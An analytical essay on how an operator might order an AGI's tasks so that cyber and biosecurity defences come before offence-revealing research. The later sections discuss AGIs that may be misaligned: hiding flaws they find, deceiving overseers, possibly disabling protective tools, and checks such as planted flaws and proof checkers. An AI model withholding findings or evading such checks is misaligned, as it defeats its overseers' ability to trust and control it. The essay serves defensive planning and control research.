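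Waiting also gives power to whoever decides when it ends. Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners, and the companies it left out had to compete with them, or defend themselves, using a weaker model. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work. Governments could decide instead, but they can be unpredictable. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the American government's erratic decisions about access to advanced models are pushing some users towards Chinese open-weight ones. Price matters too, since a typical job costs $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable. If enough customers leave, a cautious developer loses both income and influence over how people use AI.

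### When does one developer's restraint help?

If the developer is well ahead of everyone else, its restraint can delay an attack by the length of its lead. The delay shrinks as the number of rivals grows. Suppose four rivals could each discover and publish a piece of offensive knowledge. Each has the same chance of doing so every month, and would take a year on average. If they work independently, the first will publish after three months on average, so the developer's restraint delays publication by three months. If two of the four agree to hold back too, the average delay is six months, and if three do, it is a year.

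Persuading the last rival may be very hard. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Forcing everyone to wait would be harder still. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It adds that this was possible partly because the weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no ingredient as easy to control once the weights are public.

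Cooperation between a few leading developers is more realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found encryption weaknesses and both withheld the details, so these stayed secret even after the second discovery. A defence also already existed, because the weaknesses don't affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards. But many organisations will probably take longer than the two companies to adopt those standards, and OpenAI warns in the companies' joint statement that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing such research.

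The statement also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Where that is true, a developer that refuses to look for a weakness leaves it for someone else to find, and that could be an attacker. The developer would do better to search early, warn those who can fix the problem and restrict the details while they fix it. Where few others are looking, or the search is too hard for them, postponing the research can delay the discovery for years. Esvelt believed in 2021 that pandemic viruses were such a case.

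Holding back a dangerous task achieves least once an open-weight model can do it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks it received. If such a model can already find a flaw in a program, an AGI developer protects nobody by withholding it from the program's maintainers. The developer may still have good reason to withhold a working exploit, because releasing one would save less skilled attackers time and effort.

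## What would a workable order of tasks look like?

An operator who wants defences in place before the AGI reveals offensive knowledge needs a rule for when each task may start. With a fixed list, the AGI completes every defensive task before it begins anything else. With pairs, each offence-revealing task waits only for its matching defence. With gates, a task may start once adoption of a defence reaches a level the operator chose in advance.

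### Fixed lists, pairs and gates

A fixed list is the easiest rule to follow and is easy for outsiders to check, but it delays harmless research. If the list contains twelve defensive tasks that take a month each, research on wheat yields has to wait a year, although none of those defences makes wheat research safer. The wait may be much longer, because the patching task never really ends. The list also treats a defence as complete when the AGI has finished its part, even if nobody has installed it.

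Lists go out of date too. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, points out that most of the seven research categories in the American policy of July 2026 appeared in a 2004 report. The policy mentions mirror organisms in a footnote. Wain-Hobson approves of its case-by-case review of borderline research, because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

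Pairing each risky task with its own defence would let the wheat research start immediately. A search for flaws in a database program would wait until somebody was ready to fix them, but it would not have to wait for unrelated defences, such as a wastewater laboratory in every city. However, reviewers can only match a defence to a danger they foresee. Suppose a project will produce five results that could help an attacker, and reviewers have an independent 80% chance of foreseeing each one. There is a 67% chance that they will miss at least one, which would then have no defence ready.

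Defences that work regardless of the type of attack, such as clean air, may protect people against some dangers that reviewers miss. Reviewers should also examine all the research in the queue, including projects that seem harmless. Mondaq reports that American institutions with federal life sciences funding now have to review all their life sciences research.

Gates take account of adoption. For example, the AGI might start predicting dangerous viruses only when 80% of the companies that make gene-length DNA screen their orders. But such a gate may take years to open, or never open. If 35% of companies screen now and the share rises by five percentage points a year, the operator will wait nine years. If a rival could make the same predictions within months, most of that wait would give no protection. The gate could also stay closed because nobody knows how many companies screen.

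A gate can open too early if the operator measures the wrong thing. The share of companies that refuse a dangerous test order would be a better measure than the number that have installed screening software. Installations are easy to count, but many suppliers that claim to screen have shipped such orders.

Each gate therefore needs a review date and someone other than the developer to decide what happens then. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes checkpoints for a US government project to build AGI. Developers would have to show that the next stage is safe, and a board would have the legal authority to stop them from starting it. A separate team would only estimate the risks, because people who also manage the project might let its goals distort their estimates. She suggests that the board could require a simple majority for reversible decisions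 and a supermajority for decisions that may be irreversible. Starting a task that reveals offensive knowledge would therefore need a supermajority, since the knowledge may be impossible to take back.

### A queue of eight tasks

The queue below uses invented numbers to illustrate how the three rules combine. Some defences start immediately, other tasks wait for a matching defence, and the most dangerous tasks have gates with review dates.

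| Task | Output | Recipients | Matching defence | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect unknown pathogens in wastewater | Software that flags unusual sequences | Public health laboratories | None needed | None |
| Rewrite a file-reading library in a memory-safe language | New code, with tests that compare it with the old code | Everyone | None needed | None |
| Patch reported flaws | Patches | Maintainers, then all users | Automatic updates | None, but the AGI works at a pace maintainers can manage |
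| Search a database program for new flaws | A list of flaws | The program's maintainers and a paid repair team | A patch for each flaw | Fewer than 50 reported flaws are waiting for a patch |
| Find DNA orders that evade screening | Designs that the screening software misses | The software's makers | An update to the software | The makers can distribute an update within two weeks |
| Study the microbes in sewers | Hard to predict | Vetted researchers | Wastewater detection | The detection system covers 100 cities |
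| Study new ways to attack operating systems | Attack techniques | The systems' developers | Memory-safe code | 80% of exposed servers run rewritten code, with a review every three months |
| Predict which animal viruses could spread among people | A ranking of viruses | A few vaccine developers | Detection, DNA screening and protective equipment | 80% of gene-length DNA companies refuse a test order, with a review every six months |

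Research with no bearing on weapons doesn't need a place in the queue. The AGI can do it whenever computing power is free.

The patching backlog determines when the search of the database program can start. If 300 reported flaws are waiting and maintainers release ten patches a week, the search can begin after about 25 weeks. But if other people report ten new flaws a week, the backlog never shrinks, so the search never begins. The operator could pay for a repair team that doubles the number of weekly patches, which would bring the wait back to about 25 weeks.

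On a gate's review date, reviewers decide whether to open it. At each review of the virus ranking, they would ask whether anyone else could now produce the ranking. They would probably keep the gate closed if nobody could, and open it if a public model could, perhaps with limits on who receives the results.

### When a task has to move

Suppose the AGI starts rewriting the file-reading library. To check that the new version behaves like the old one, it opens millions of files with both and records every difference. Most of the differences are harmless, but forty of the files let an attacker take control of any computer that still uses the old version. The operator had planned to publish these files as tests alongside the new code.

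In the small model from earlier, suppose the full offensive knowledge would create a hazard of 2% a year and the existing threat is 0.5% a year. Users take three years to switch to the new library, which then removes nine-tenths of the hazard. Over ten years, the rewrite removes 3.15 percentage points of the existing risk. The operator had guessed that the tests would release 5% of the full hazard (*q* = 0.05), which would have added about 0.4 points. If they release 60% instead, they add about 4.4 points, and publishing the rewrite with its tests does more harm than good.

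The operator therefore postpones the release. The AGI gives the forty files only to the maintainers, who fix the old library first. If those fixes remove nine-tenths of the danger and users install them within three months, the leak adds only about 1.5 points even if attackers learn everything from the fixes, so the rewrite is then worth releasing.

One piece of general research in the study of sewer microbes should be done earlier. The wastewater system counts genetic fragments, and if these last longer in cold sewers, the count could rise during a cold week without any new infections. To distinguish this from an outbreak, the AGI needs to know how quickly the fragments break down. But that question is part of the microbe study, which can't start until the detection system covers 100 cities, and cities may not want a system that keeps raising false alarms.

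The operator can break the deadlock by taking this question out of the larger study and answering it immediately. The AGI analyses fragments from harmless microbes and reports only how fast they disappear. The question of how long live viruses survive outside the body stays in the larger study, which runs later, because it would interest an attacker more.

### The case for AI safety research

Some researchers would put AI safety research first. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which help even more. If safety research depends on people, who are slow and scarce, he expects AI to become too capable to control unless developers hold back a great deal. He therefore wants to use AI for safety research too, ideally during what he calls the "sweet spot", a period when AI can greatly improve safety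 but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. He isn't sure that such a period will come, or that it would last long.

Carlsmith's view partly overlaps with a defence-first queue. He also wants AI to improve cybersecurity and disease surveillance, because both would make it harder for a rogue AI to gain power. But he considers alignment research more important, and an operator with limited computing power would have to choose which to prioritise.

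Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes research that people can check by experiment or mathematics from conceptual research, which they can check only by thinking and arguing. For example, researchers can test a method for detecting deception on models they have trained to deceive, but they can't test an overall plan for controlling superintelligence in advance. Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating the experimental work, and would use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual research.

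In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one commenter objects that when an AI reviewer points out a missing idea, a person can usually confirm that it matters, but nobody can confirm the AI's claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answers that other sciences have similar problems and that companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve them. This reply is reasonable if the AI is honest, but he concedes that the problem would be much harder if the AI were deliberately withholding ideas.

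Others think AI can't help enough, or safely enough, until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. Carlsmith attributes a strong version of this view to the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. As he understands their view, people would first need to enhance their own abilities, which would probably require a long pause in AI development. If they are right, no ordering of an AGI's tasks would be enough.

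The same tests apply to AI safety research. A study of how users get past a model's refusals helps the model's developer fix the weaknesses, but the results would also help attackers. An operator could start with methods for detecting deception and postpone the study of refusals until the developer is ready to make fixes.

### The case for forecasting and coordination

Forethought argues for tools that help people anticipate events and reach agreements. *Design sketches* (2026) describes a system that would turn a vague question into several precise ones, estimate the probability of each and explain its answers. Another would simulate hundreds of futures to show what might follow from a decision. Forethought thinks forecasting is a promising task for AI because questions eventually get answers, so developers can score the predictions and train on the results. Long-range scenarios are harder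 to check, since nobody will know until 2030 whether a scenario about 2030 was informative.

A forecast is most useful before the operator has chosen which defences to build. Suppose either an attack on software or an attack with a pathogen, but not both, will become possible in six months, and the AGI can build a defence against only one of them by then. If the operator guesses wrong, people are exposed for another six months while the AGI builds the other defence. If the two attacks are equally likely, the average exposure is three months. A forecast with an 80% chance of being right cuts it to 1.2 months. The forecast is therefore worth doing first if it delays the defences by less than 1.8 months.

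Coordination tools could allow more time for all the other defences. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that a secure AI system could act as a trusted intermediary, letting groups use sensitive information in negotiations without disclosing it to each other. Two AI developers might use one to check that neither was working on a dangerous task. However, tools for making binding commitments could also help someone make credible threats. Forethought thinks tools for forecasting and understanding events are most likely to help if many people have them.

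The choice between safety research and forecasting and coordination tools depends partly on how AI develops. Forethought considers preparations for automated safety research especially important if AI goes suddenly from modest effects to superintelligence, because people would have little time to use better forecasts. If progress is gradual, these tools have more time to prove useful. An operator who doesn't know how fast progress will be could start with a short forecasting task, since it would probably need little computing power, and then give safety research a large share of the remaining computing power.

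### If the AGI may not be aligned

Defensive work can give an AGI access to hospital computers, DNA suppliers and the software that runs power stations. If the AGI may not share its operators' goals, the operators should first ask for outputs that somebody can check without trusting it. A laboratory can measure how many particles an air filter removes, no matter who designed it. A ranking of dangerous viruses is much harder to check, because the most convincing test would be a dangerous experiment.

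Software offers a stronger kind of check. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that an AI can find the proof that a complicated program is safe. People then need to understand only the specification and a proof checker that may be just a few hundred lines long, not the program or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect early successes in cybersecurity, where specifications are easier to write than they are for a rule such as "don't harm humans".

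Tobias Philipp built a system of this kind, described in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026). Many security tools use a program called a solver to find out whether something is possible, such as an attacker reaching a protected server. Anyone can check a route the solver finds by following it, but when the solver reports that there is no route, people have nothing to inspect, and solvers are sometimes wrong. Philipp's system accepts such a report only if it comes with a certificate, a step-by-step proof that a checker can follow.

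One of his examples is a puzzle about two statements, *x* and *y*, with four conditions:

1. *x* is true or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

The certificate proves that nothing satisfies all four conditions. If *x* is false, condition 1 requires *y* to be true, which breaks condition 2, so *x* has to be true. Condition 3 then requires *y* to be true, which breaks condition 4. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, so the checker never has to search for them.

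AI agents wrote all of Philipp's code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications. The system certified all 3,726 solver answers from one set of programs. It also helped find errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack. But the tools that enforced the agents' working rules failed in six places, which he then fixed.

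People using these methods still have to trust many things, including compilers, the programs that read input files and their own judgement of the specification. Philipp's protective tools run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent might be able to disable them. An operator worried about a hostile AGI should run the checker on a machine that the AGI can't reach.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) objects that people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from a powerful AI, and that the verification itself may have weaknesses. This is a good reason not to rely on proofs for every task in the queue, but it doesn't count against asking for the provable outputs first.

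The commenter's point about missing ideas also applies to defensive tasks. A tester can confirm every flaw on the AGI's list but can't be sure that the AGI reported everything it found. The operator could secretly plant 20 known flaws before the search. An AGI that found them all but had a 10% chance of hiding each one would have only a 12% chance of reporting all 20. This check works only if the AGI can't recognise the planted flaws, so the operator should also have an unrelated system search the same program.

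The order should depend on the thinking each task requires as well as its output. Arbital's *Minimality principle*, from an online reference work on AI alignment, recommends that the first AGI carry out the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking, even if another plan involves fewer actions that look risky. By this standard, rewriting a library is a better early task than negotiating between governments, because a good negotiator needs a detailed understanding of people and could use it to manipulate them. Research on how AIs deceive their overseers is also a worrying task for an AGI that might want to deceive its own. An operator could start with small experiments that people can repeat themselves.

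Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system that carries out limited orders, has only the power it needs for each one, and can ask its users questions before and during the work. Every task in the queue could take this form and have a clear end point. A commenter on the entry warns that asking people about every important decision would quickly become impractical.

The time people have for checking therefore limits how fast the AGI can safely work. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. She proposes a hard limit on the speed-up so that reviewers can keep pace. If an operator starts with tasks that a proof checker can mostly verify, reviewers can spend their time on the specifications and the outputs that no program can judge.
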